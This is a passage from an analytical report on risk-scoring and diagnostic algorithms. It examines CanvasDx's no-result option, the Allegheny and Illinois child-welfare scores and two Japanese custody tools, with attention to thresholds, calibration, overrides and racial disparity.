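*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial that supported the FDA's decision. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa. They enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six states. A caregiver or doctor was worried about each child's development, but none had an autism diagnosis. Only 425 completed both the test and the specialist assessment, partly because nine sites closed during the pandemic.

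For the reference diagnosis, a specialist examined each child in person. A second specialist reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination without knowing the first one's conclusion. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided. The second specialist agreed with the first in 79% of cases.

| CanvasDx result | Autism | Another developmental condition | Neither | All children | Per 100 children |
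|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 | 18 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 | 68 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 | 13 |

Out of every 100 children, the test gave a result for about 32 and left the other 68 to specialists. About 14 of those 68 had autism, 48 had another developmental condition and six had neither. A doctor who took "no result" to mean "no autism" would have missed almost half of the autistic children in the trial.

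The positive predictive value was 80.8% (63 of 78), with a 95% confidence interval from 70.3% to 88.8%. The negative predictive value was 98.2% (56 of 57), but with so few negative answers the true value could be as low as 90.6%. All 15 children with a false positive had another developmental condition, and in a third of these cases one of the specialists had diagnosed autism.

### What the missing answers prevented

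Megerian and colleagues write that without the no-result option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These figures count every missing answer as an error, which no single threshold could produce. If the test had called all 290 children negative, it would have been right about the 232 without autism. If it had called them all positive, it would have been right about the 58 with autism. The trial's counts give the following results for these two extremes:

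| Children between the thresholds | Autism missed | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result | 1 | 15 | 80.8% | 98.2% |
| All called negative | 59 | 15 | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| All called positive | 1 | 247 | 32.9% | 98.2% |

Giving these children no result instead of a negative one prevented 58 missed diagnoses but required 290 specialist assessments, or five for each missed diagnosis prevented.

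The test might have met the FDA's minimums without withholding any results. Suppose 14 of the 40 highest-scoring children in the no-result group had autism. A single threshold just below those 40 would then have given every child an answer, with a positive predictive value of 65.3% and a negative predictive value of 85.3%. Both values would have met the minimums, but the test would have missed 45 of the 122 autistic children.

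The specialists did not find the no-result cases much harder than the others. Among autistic children, they were "completely certain" of the diagnosis in 71% of those with a positive result and 64% of those with no result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the scorers in the sleep study, who worked from the program's inputs, these specialists examined each child directly.

### More answers after the trial

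CanvasDx has since given answers more often. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, cites an analysis of 254 children who took the test in ordinary practice. Of these, 63.0% received an answer, and the positive predictive value was 92.4%.

More than half of these children (54.7%) had autism, compared with 29% in the trial. That difference alone can explain the better predictive value. If autistic and non-autistic children had each received the test's possible results at the same rates as in the trial, the higher share of autism would have raised the positive predictive value to about 92.6%. But it would have raised the share of children with an answer only from 32% to about 39%. Part of the remaining increase may come from new thresholds. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that a 2023 change to the thresholds increased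 the share of definite answers without altering accuracy.

In April 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds based on new data without a new application, as long as the company follows the agreed testing procedure (FDA, 2025). The stated aim is to return a result in more cases while maintaining or improving both predictive values. An office could write a similar plan for changing its own review threshold.

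The test now also grades the cases in which it returns no result. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) lists the grades as low, moderate and high. In the data Cognoa used to define them, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these grades, respectively, had autism. Child protection staff could use such grades to decide which pending case to open first.

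Resnik and colleagues tried the test on 28 children at a Washington hospital, and it returned a result for 22. The specialists' diagnoses matched 20 of those results. However, the specialists had seen the test results before making their diagnoses, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement in the blinded trial.

### Varied videos and untrained raters

Cognoa trains its video analysts and requires them to have a master's degree and at least five years of relevant experience. A cheaper service might have to use whatever videos and raters it can get. In *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) tested whether withholding answers helps under those conditions. They used four simpler models, which an earlier project had trained on medical records, instead of CanvasDx.

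The 1,031 videos came from parents, clinics, a mobile game and YouTube, and 588 showed a child with autism. Raters, made up of 56 clinicians and 50 non-clinicians (students and online workers), answered 30 questions about each video. The non-clinicians supplied 63% of the ratings. The models used the median rating for each question.

Earlier tests of such models had reported an accuracy of at least 92%. Here it was between 62% and 72%. Ko and colleagues chose one model with similar sensitivity and specificity and tried about two million pairs of thresholds. For each limit on the no-result share, they selected the pair with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity:

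| Highest no-result share allowed | Accuracy of the answers given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 85.9% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 74.9% |

Withholding up to half the answers raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. If the model withheld the full 30% allowed, that was about 309 answers, of which about 153 would have been wrong. Those answers were no more accurate than a coin toss, so withholding them made sense.

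The remaining errors are more worrying. At the 50% limit, the model answered only when its probability of autism was below 0.165 or above 0.846. If those probabilities had been accurate, at most 16.5% of its answers would have been wrong, and probably far fewer, but 18.4% were. Poor input can evidently lead to a confident wrong answer as well as a middling probability. Taking the median may contribute, because it hides disagreement between raters. A system could instead withhold an answer when its raters disagree too much, whatever the model's probability.

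The same problem could affect a counselling program when a child gives short or evasive replies. The Korean researchers did not test this.

Real performance could be worse than the table shows. Ko and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same videos, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results. They also left out videos that raters considered unscorable, and parents' videos where a clinician's impression contradicted the reported diagnosis. Their results don't support their claim that reaching 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would require withholding about 20–30% of answers. Those two rates add up to 160%, but the best sum in their results is 153% at the 30% limit and 156% at 40%.

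The study also shows how much sensitivity and specificity depend on where the two thresholds are set. With up to half the answers withheld, thresholds of 0.16 and 0.76 gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 71%. Moving them to 0.26 and 0.93 lowered sensitivity to 67% and raised specificity to 90%. A child-abuse office could face a similar choice between two settings that leave the same number of cases pending, where one misses fewer abused children and the other wrongly flags fewer families.

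### What child protection can use

A child protection office could follow the procedure used for CanvasDx by setting separate accuracy requirements for positive and negative results, fixing the thresholds before the trial, and publishing the share of cases that get no result. In a usability study, Cognoa also asked doctors what they would do after each result, including "no result", and all of them understood the three results. An office could run a similar study to check whether its staff understand "pending".

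The autism test's numbers are not suitable for child-abuse assessments. A positive predictive value of 65% means that 35 of every 100 positive results are false. In the autism trial, the children with false positives all had conditions that might benefit from similar early treatment, but a family falsely accused of abuse gets no such benefit.

A no-result share of 68% would also overwhelm most offices. The office in the earlier example, which handles 400 cases a month, would have about 273 without a result but time to review only 100. A child without an autism result joins the specialist waiting list they would have joined anyway, and families may wait up to 18 months between screening and diagnosis. The wait can delay treatment, and the FDA named a missing result as one possible cause of a missed diagnosis. But the child is not usually in danger while waiting, whereas an abused child may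 be at risk the same evening.

CanvasDx also depends on the caregiver, who answers questions and films the child. In an abuse case, the caregiver may be the suspect or afraid of the suspect. The FDA summary warns that the test may be unreliable for children with known or suspected neglect, and the trial excluded children with a history of it. So even as an autism test, CanvasDx has no trial evidence for many of the children whom protection agencies see.

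The largest difference is that autism diagnoses are easier to check than findings of abuse. Autism specialists sometimes disagree, but they share diagnostic criteria and can examine the child again a year later. Nobody can re-examine what happened in a home on a particular night, and professionals' labels for abuse are unreliable. If an office reports that 98% of its program's "no abuse" answers were right, it should also say who judged them and what that person knew about the child.

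## Risk-score cut-offs in Allegheny County and Illinois

CanvasDx gives no result when its score falls between two thresholds. Two American child-protection tools had cut-offs that marked high risk instead of uncertainty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a high score starts an investigation unless a supervisor stops it. In Illinois, caseworkers received high scores that rated thousands of children as likely to die or suffer serious injury.

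### What the Allegheny score measures

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. State law requires an investigation to begin within 24 hours for reports of abuse or severe neglect. These made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The tool covers the remaining reports, which concern problems such as less severe neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. It can give a score only if at least one person named in the report already has a county record. Until December 2016, that person had to be a child.

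The first version predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again in that time. It drew more than 800 items from county records on the people named in a report, including jail, probation, mental-health and benefits records. Only 112 of the items affected the score.

A second version replaced it in November 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the new version predicts only removal, because a high chance of a new report could simply mean that the parents were fighting over custody. The developers also left out benefits records and added birth records and the allegation itself, which the first version had ignored.

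The score runs from 1 to 20, and each step covers 5% of the children in past referrals. A score of 20 therefore means a child ranks in the top 5%, and is not a probability. Screeners see the highest score among the children on a referral, which helps explain why scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children but about 24% of referrals.

In a randomly chosen pair of one child whom a court later removed and one who stayed at home, the second version gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time. The developers had reported 77% to 78% for the first version, but they had split some siblings between the training and test data, which inflated the result. For the same reason, an office that tests a threshold should keep each family's cases together.

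### Where the county put its cut-offs

The developers chose the first cut-off to catch as many "Act 33" cases as possible, which are deaths and near-deaths from suspected abuse that Pennsylvania counties must review. Of 123 such cases, 60 (49%) scored above the cut-off, 37 were in the next band down, 19 in the medium band and 7 in the low band.

This aim can't determine a cut-off by itself, because a lower cut-off always catches more cases. The result also provides little evidence about prevention. The incident happened more than 50 days after the referral in only 18 cases, so the test mostly shows that the score identifies families where a tragedy has already happened or is about to.

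The rules have changed twice since then:

| | August 2016 | November 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate by default | Removal score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or under | No change |
| Do not investigate by default | No such rule | Score of 10 or less and all children 12 or older | Score of 12 or less and all children 7 or older |
| Share above the upper cut-off | 24% of referrals | 24% of referrals | 25% of children |
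| Share under the low-risk rule | None | 4% of referrals | 9% of children |

County documents differ slightly, with one summary giving the first cut-off as "above 18" and another putting the age limit at under 16. When either default applies, the second version shows the screener a message instead of the number. A supervisor can override either default but must give a written reason for not investigating a high-risk referral.

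The low-risk rule depends on age as well as score because young children are in the most danger if the score is wrong. Staff still decide in the ordinary way when a baby has a score of 3.

Because the score is a rank, the developers could predict how many referrals would exceed the cut-off, but only while the families stayed similar. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) applied the same scoring to two periods. The high-risk rule would have covered 22.0% of children in 2015–16 and covered 25.4% in 2019–20. An office with fixed staffing would have had to handle about 15% more default investigations per 1,000 children.

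### The riskiest families are also the most uncertain

The developers' figures for the first version show the share of children in each band whom a court removed from home within two years. The last column adds the entropy of that share.

| Band | Share of referrals | Investigated before the tool | Removed within two years | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 24% | 1.8% | 0.090 |
| Medium | 28% | 36% | 4.4% | 0.180 |
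| High | 27% | 49% | 8.9% | 0.300 |
| Investigate by default | 24% | 75% | 22.3% | 0.531 |

Risk and uncertainty are different, but here they rise together because removal is rare. Uncertainty is greatest when the removal rate is 50%, and no band comes close to that. Even among the 7% of children with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 36%. A program that had to answer "removal" or "no removal" would therefore answer "no removal" in every band, and that answer would be least certain in the top band.

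An uncertainty threshold would pick out much the same families as the county's cut-off, but staff would handle them differently. Someone has to read the file of a "pending" case and decide, whereas a case above the county's cut-off has to be investigated, which can take up to 60 days, unless a supervisor explains why not. Referrals averaged about 1,000 a month in the first years of the tool, and at that rate the county's rule would lead to about 240 investigations a month before any supervisor overrides.

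Staff consider every referral whatever its score, so the cut-off does not save them any reading, and the tool decides no case without a human. The savings have to come from fewer investigations of low-risk families.

The county does have something close to a "pending" answer, the field screen, in which a worker visits the home before anyone decides whether to investigate. Staff choose when to use it, without the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that about 10% of referrals get a field screen. Staff ordered 82% of these because a child was under four and 16% because they wanted more information. Uncertainty therefore leads to about 16 visits a month, compared with 240 investigations opened by default because of risk.

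### How often supervisors overrode the defaults

Between December 2016 and November 2018, supervisors overrode 39% of the automatic recommendations to investigate, so the rule worked more like advice than a requirement.

Overrides became less common under the second version. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince do not report them directly, but their investigation rates show how often staff departed from the defaults:

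| Band | Share of children, 2019–20 | Investigated, 2015–16 | Investigated, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not investigate by default | 9% | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 23% | 47% | 40% |
| High | 27% | 52% | 53% |
| Investigate by default | 25% | 51% | 82% |
| All children | 100% | 45% | 50% |

The tool did not exist in 2015–16, so the evaluators scored those children afterwards. About 6% of the children in 2019–20 have no band. Supervisors overrode the high-risk default for about 18% of children and the low-risk default for about 19%. Adjusting for differences between the two periods raises these figures to 23% and 26%.

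The default seems to have mattered more than the score. In the "high" band, where screeners saw a number but no default, the investigation rate hardly changed. Just above the cut-off, it rose by 31 percentage points. As a result, the top band's share of investigated children rose from 25% to 42%. The total number of investigations rose much less, because staff investigated fewer children in the lower bands.

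Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of two other changes. From July 2019, the county opened full investigations of most new reports about families it was already working with, and the pandemic began in March 2020.

Supervisors used overrides to decline investigations of 928 children in the top band, and a court removed 26 of them (2.8%) from their homes within 180 days. Among the children in that band whom staff did investigate, the rate was 9.3%. Supervisors probably picked out some of the less dangerous cases, although part of the gap arises because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

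Staff also found families who needed help by overriding the low-risk default. Of the 339 children they investigated this way, 54 (16%) went on to receive services. Among the 1,402 whom staff did not investigate, a court removed four from home within 180 days. Following either default in every case would have caused additional errors.

What counts as an error also depends on the outcome, so an office needs to choose one before it can judge a cut-off. If the outcome is removal from home, most flags in the top band look like false alarms, because 78% of those children stayed at home for the next two years, by the developers' figures. But about half of those investigated in 2019–20 received services, and the investigators who made that decision never saw the score.

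### When the tool showed wrong scores

During the tool's first year, a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some referrals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with the displayed scores and with the scores the tool should have shown. The decisions followed the correct scores more closely, although the screeners had never seen them.

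Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) takes this as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. In the same study, decisions matched the risk of removal better after the tool's introduction than in the year before, so staff had not ignored it.

Screeners who ignored the score could have produced the same result. The correct score summarises a family's history, which screeners can look up themselves, so their decisions would seem to follow the correct score even if they never looked at it. The study shows that staff had good information of their own, but it is weaker evidence that they noticed particular scores were wrong.

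The screeners' own information protected these families. They read every referral and knew what the caller had alleged, which the first version of the tool did not take into account. A review threshold based on confidence might have missed many of the faulty cases, because a wrong input can produce a confident wrong score. If the system had closed confident cases without human review, no screener could have disagreed with those scores.

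In 2022 interviews that the county summarises, some screeners described pressure to follow the score, or reluctance to do the extra work of overriding it. They also did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different entries to find out.

### Racial disparity with and without discretion

If the cut-off alone decided which referrals to investigate, Black families would be investigated far more often than others. In the developers' test of the first version, using a model without race as an input, 51% of the referrals above the cut-off concerned Black children, compared with 37% of all referrals. About a third of Black children's referrals were above the cut-off, compared with fewer than a fifth of everyone else's. With race included, the Black share above the cut-off was 56%. The 2017 report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services recommends leaving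 race out, but warns that other inputs, such as criminal records, still carry some of the same information.

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed screeners. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the workers' decisions. The workers looked at each case as a whole and allowed for what the score left out.

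When research on the tool drew press attention in April 2022, county officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers can always override the tool (Medical Xpress, 2022). The county never based decisions on the score alone, but a county that wants to make overrides harder needs to know what decisions the score would produce without them.

The county also points to evidence that the tool reduced disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports it did not affect as a control. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

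These two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff with and without the tool, among families with similar scores. Staff using a tool can be more even-handed than either the staff or the tool alone.

Equal treatment at each score still leaves a gap overall if Black children have higher scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures show this:

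| Share of children investigated | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16, as recorded | 42.2% | 49.0% | 6.7 points |
| 2019–20, as recorded | 43.2% | 56.6% | 13.5 points |
| 2015–16, adjusted | 44.1% | 49.1% | 5.0 points |
| 2019–20, adjusted | 47.1% | 50.5% | 3.4 points |

The gap the county cites is adjusted to compare children with similar scores, ages and histories. It narrowed, but by so little that the change could be chance. The recorded gap, which families will see when they judge whether the system treats their neighbourhood fairly, doubled. Some of that increase comes from changes in who was reported and from the new rule on families with open cases, so the tool did not cause all of it.

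The adjusted comparison is fair only if a given score means the same for every child, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. The second version ranked a removed child above one who wasn't removed 77% of the time for non-Black children and 74% for Black children. When Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with hospital records, they found that a high-risk referral was associated with 89% higher odds of a hospital visit for an injury among non-Black children, but only 41% higher odds among Black children. A high score was therefore a weaker sign of physical harm for Black children, who received high scores more often.

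### Illinois and the 100% probability

Illinois showed caseworkers a probability, whereas Allegheny County showed a rank. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used a $366,000 program called Rapid Safety Feedback, from the Florida non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, the program searched the department's files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. It presented the score to caseworkers as the percentage chance that the child would die or suffer serious injury within two years.

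The Tribune found 4,100 children with a probability of 90% or more and 369 with 100%. Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, both under two years old, died after several abuse allegations but were not among these children.

The Chronicle of Social Change adds that the 4,100 were about 2% of the children assessed, which implies a total of about 205,000. If the probabilities had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. Suppose the true rate among all the children was one in 1,000, or 205 children. Even if the program had placed every one of them in the top group, only 5% of its warnings would have been right. (The rate is invented, but it shows how far from 90% a useful warning about a rare event can be.)

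The state ended the program in December 2017. Its director, Beverly Walker, told the Tribune that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much" and said it had not predicted "any of the bad cases", according to the Associated Press (2017). Two missed deaths are too few to judge how well the program ranked children. A proper test would count how many of all the children who died or were seriously injured had been ranked in the top 2%.

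Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases and did not predict death or injury. It also blamed errors in the state's data, which it said the department had acknowledged. With its first point, Eckerd conceded the main problem, which is that the score is not a probability of harm. Staff can use it to put the most worrying cases first, but without a probability they cannot weigh the risk to a child against the burden of a review or the harm of a false accusation.

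An uncertainty threshold would not have fixed the program, because it would have sent experts the children scored near 50% and none of the 4,100. Recalibration could have lowered the percentages to believable levels, but it would not have ranked the two children who died any higher.

The Tribune reported that caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed by alerts". Allegheny County's cut-off applies to 24% of referrals, while the Illinois warnings covered 2% of children, so the number of alerts alone does not explain this reaction. The difference lies in the response each alert requires. A score of 18 in Allegheny County calls for an investigation, which about half of all referrals received anyway. A 95% chance that a child will die or suffer serious injury calls for an emergency response, which no department can give 4,100 children at once.

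Ignoring the warnings was also unsafe. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* found that private agencies had to accept families for support at home even when a child had a 99% score. The inspector general argued that such a score, whatever its statistical value, should have prompted someone to ask whether the child was safe at home. Staff who have seen many false 99% scores have no way to tell when one is correct.

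### Where the tools stand now

Allegheny County still uses its tool and advises other places on similar ones, according to its Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In 2024, Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas were also using screening scores, and Larimer has tested its score in a randomized trial. Oregon, however, stopped using an algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for a statewide tool, partly because of concerns about racial equity.

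Most American agencies still assess risk with forms that caseworkers fill in by hand. About two thirds of states use a version of one called Structured Decision Making. These forms also have cut-offs, which are not necessarily better than a predictive model's. In a Californian comparison that the county cites, 74.9% of the children a model ranked in the top 7% for risk later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the form rated highest.

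In its 2024 summary, Allegheny County said it planned to give screeners feedback on their overrides and was considering showing separate scores for several outcomes. Feedback could help supervisors learn which of their overrides were right. Separate scores might show that a child has a low risk of removal but a high risk of injury, although screeners would still not know how uncertain each score is.

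## Two Japanese scoring tools and why staff did not rely on them

Japan has tried two tools that score a child's need for temporary custody. The national tool gave some scores as a range, so staff could see which were uncertain, but the Children and Families Agency postponed its release after a trial on 100 past cases. Mie Prefecture has used a different tool since 2020. Press reports blamed that tool for a four-year-old girl's death, although staff had hardly used it in her case.

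Japan's child guidance centres, the local child protection offices, can remove a child under 18 from home, in principle for up to two months. In fiscal year 2022, centres handled 214,843 abuse consultations and took children into custody for abuse 29,860 times, according to *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), an Osaka University review of both tools.

### What the national tool calculated

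The national tool cost about one billion yen from 2021 on and was trained on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff entered whether each of 91 items applied, such as an injury to a particular part of the body or a certain attitude in the parent. The tool then gave a custody score and a recurrence score, each from 0 to 100.

Japan's health ministry had described both measures in *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について* (2022), when it planned the project. The first shows how often centres took children with similar answers into custody in the past, and the second shows the likelihood that someone will report the child again, so neither is a probability of abuse.

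The ministry also presented an encouraging test of a research model on 1,731 randomly chosen past cases from Mie:

| | Centre took the child into custody | Centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model: custody needed | 165 | 77 |
| Model: custody not needed | 84 | 1,405 |

The research model agreed with the centres in 91% of cases, but a model that always answered "not needed" would have agreed in 86%, because centres took custody in only 249 cases. The research model missed 84 of those, about a third. The test also treats the centres' past decisions as correct, so if a centre wrongly left a child at home and the model would have done the same, the model's answer counts as correct.

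### The trial on 100 past cases

In fiscal year 2024, centres at ten local authorities tried the national tool on 100 of their own past cases. Senior staff compared each custody score with their own judgement:

| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too high | 13 |
| Too low | 41 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 |
| No such objection | 38 |

Staff disagreed with the score in 54 of the 62 cases. In the other eight, the tool had indicated that it could not place the case precisely, which is close to a "pending" answer. A newspaper headline combined the two groups into a 60% error rate.

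The 54 disagreements are not proven errors either, because the trial compared the scores only with staff opinion and not with what later happened to the children. Checking outcomes would be difficult, since a child who stays safe in custody might have been safe at home too, but without that check the trial can't show whether the tool or the staff were right.

When staff disagreed with the score, they called it too low three times as often as too high. If both complaints were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 trials.

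One likely cause is that staff could enter only whether an injury was present, not how bad it was. Suppose 100 past cases have identical answers. In 90 the injury was slight, and the centres took two of those children into custody. In the other ten it was serious, and they took all ten. The tool would give every new case with these answers a score of 12. That is about ten points too high for a slight injury, which few people would notice, but 88 points too low for a serious one.

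A shortage of places could have the same effect. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that centres often can't take a child into custody because the shelter is full. Mie's two shelters had 35 places between them. If staff left a child at home because there was no bed, a model trained on past custody decisions will treat that child as one who did not need custody. The trial figures don't distinguish between these two causes.

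### Why the agency postponed the release

Staff complained that the tool asked for too many items and still lacked important ones. An agency source cited the child's weight loss as a missing item. Outside experts said the fixed items held too little information for a risk score, but that adding more would make data entry unmanageable.

The agency concluded that few centres would use the tool after a nationwide release. It also considered the tool too inaccurate to use alone and feared it could lead staff to make wrong decisions. The agency said there must be no risk of harm to children, because custody decisions can affect whether a child lives.

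Neither a tool nor staff working without one could meet that last standard. A fairer test would compare how many children staff fail to protect with and without the tool, which the trial didn't measure. The other two reasons are stronger, because a tool that senior staff doubt in most cases is unlikely to be worth the time it takes to fill in 91 items.

The agency announced its decision in December 2024, and the press reported it in March 2025. *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes the decision as a delay to the national rollout, which is more accurate than reports that the agency had given up. The agency planned to move to a tool that learns from written case notes. It also obtained funding for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls, to cut the time staff spend on records. Kishimoto and Kudo still described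 these as plans in September 2025, and there seems to have been no public report of a national release since.

Case notes can describe how severe an injury is, so a tool that reads them might avoid some of the scores that staff found too low. Its uncertainty would need a new test, because nothing learned about the old tool's ranges would apply to it.

### What a review threshold could have done

Staff in Japan make every custody decision regardless of the score, so a "pending" result would have to trigger an extra step, such as a second opinion from a senior colleague or another visit to the child.

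The agency could easily have picked out the eight wide-range cases automatically by setting a maximum width, because the tool already calculated the range. But staff disputed the score in 54 of the other 92 cases, so removing the eight would have lowered the share of disputed scores only from 62% to 59%.

A threshold on the width of the range also misses some ambiguous cases. A range of 45 to 55 is narrow, but it means that centres took about half of such children into custody. A range of 5 to 70 may mean that the records contain few similar children. Both kinds of case deserve a second look, so the rule would need one limit for the width and another for scores near the middle.

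Neither limit would reliably catch the 41 scores that staff considered too low, because the tool's uncertainty estimates can't reflect differences between cases that its form does not record. In the invented example, the child with a serious injury gets a score of 12 based on 100 similar cases. The usual 95% range around that score is about 6 to 20, so it looks both low and precise. If the tool predicted custody or no custody, its confidence would be 0.88, and the 0.80 threshold used earlier would not send the case to an expert.

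Even a perfect threshold would have had to send 62 of the 100 cases for review to catch every score that staff doubted. At that rate, filling in the form would save little work, and money would be better spent on improving the questions than on adjusting the threshold.

### The 39% case in order

The deaths of a five-month-old boy and a ten-month-old girl in Mie Prefecture in 2012 led the prefecture to begin developing a standard risk assessment the next year. The research institute AIST later built a tablet application using six years of the prefecture's records. AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021) describes how the application estimates the severity of abuse and the likelihood of recurrence. All of Mie's child guidance centres have used it since July 2020.

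In February 2022, a nursery reported a girl with bruises on both cheeks and both ears. She had said her mother squeezed and hit her. The centre already knew the family, because the girl had spent her first two years in care before returning to her mother in March 2021.

Staff visited the home and spoke to the mother at the front door. They considered the bruises too slight to prove abuse, and the mother seemed willing to accept advice, so they decided against custody and planned regular monitoring. The system's figure of 39% came the next day, and nobody updated it after that. The girl died fifteen months later, on 26 May 2023, and police arrested her mother the following month.

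Mie's review committee (2024) found in *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* that staff had hardly used the system's output when they declined custody. Login records gave no sign that the caseworker or the supervisor had looked at the result that day. Staff used the tablets mainly to share photographs and notes. The order of events also rules out the Japan Times's report at the time that the prefecture had declined custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment".

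The committee blamed other failings. Staff should have seen the girl first, and they never checked the places where her mother said the injuries had happened. The mother made a much better impression than her history had led staff to expect, and the committee thought this made them too ready to believe that nothing was wrong.

The committee also recommended wider use of AI, once the prefecture had improved the system and trained its staff. The case alone doesn't support that recommendation, because the committee showed that staff ignored the tool but offered no evidence that it would have helped. The head of the centre later said that the 39% figure had matched the staff's own sense of the case, so seeing it a day earlier might have changed nothing.

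### What 39% meant

The figure means that the centres had taken into custody 39% of children with similar answers on Mie's risk assessment sheet. Staff based those decisions on more than whether a child had been abused. They may leave an abused child at home because a grandparent moves in, or take a child into custody because the mother is in hospital. The share of abused children among similar cases could therefore be well above or below 39%.

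The percentage also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If 39 of 100 similar children went into custody, the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 49%. If two of five did, the share is almost the same, 40%, but the interval is 5% to 85%. A caseworker who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it is based on 100 cases or five.

The girl's result of 39% was cause for concern, though headlines implied otherwise. In the ministry's random sample of Mie cases, centres took custody in 14%. Staff had removed children with results like hers almost three times as often as average, but they had also been divided about such children. As a prediction of what staff would do, 39% has an entropy of 0.669, close to the maximum of 0.693.

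A review rule could have used that division. If the prefecture had required a second opinion whenever between 20% and 80% of similar children had gone into custody, the girl's case would have become pending the next day, and someone would have had to reopen the decision.

Mie's own policy also favoured custody when staff were uncertain. In *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, Mie's child guidance centre explains that the prefecture settled its priorities before it designed the risk assessment. It accepts custody that later proves unnecessary, but not the death of a child whom staff left at home because they weren't certain. The policy ranks the two errors but doesn't quantify how much worse one is, so nobody could calculate a threshold from it. Still, it is hard to reconcile with leaving the girl at home partly because the bruises did not prove abuse.

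### When "no" means "nobody checked"

The committee also found that staff had answered "no" on the assessment sheet to questions they had not checked. These answers matter more for a review threshold than the 39% itself, because they can make a model's confidence higher than the evidence justifies.

Take an invented question, such as whether the parent's explanation fails to fit the injury. Suppose the answer is yes for 60% of abused children and 10% of others, and a child's probability of abuse is 30% before anyone asks. A genuine "no" multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9 and lowers the probability to 16%. If nobody has checked, it should stay at 30%. Here is what happens if staff skip three such questions and mark them all "no" (assuming that the answers are independent once it is known whether the child was abused):

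| Unchecked questions marked "no" | Calculated probability of abuse | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.96 | 0.156 |

The less staff know about the child, the safer the child appears and the higher the model's confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the case goes to a reviewer if staff fill in the form honestly, but a single false "no" is enough for it to skip review.

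Training the model on sheets with the same fault doesn't solve the problem. If staff skip the question in half of all cases, the trained model treats "no" as weak evidence and lowers the probability only to 24%. That is too high for a child whom staff checked and too low for one they didn't.

Adding a third answer, "not checked", to the form would remedy this. The software can then calculate the probability twice, once with every unchecked question counted as "yes" and once with every one counted as "no". In the example, the probability lies between 16% and 72% with one unchecked question, and between about 4% and 99% with three. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the case should go to a reviewer.

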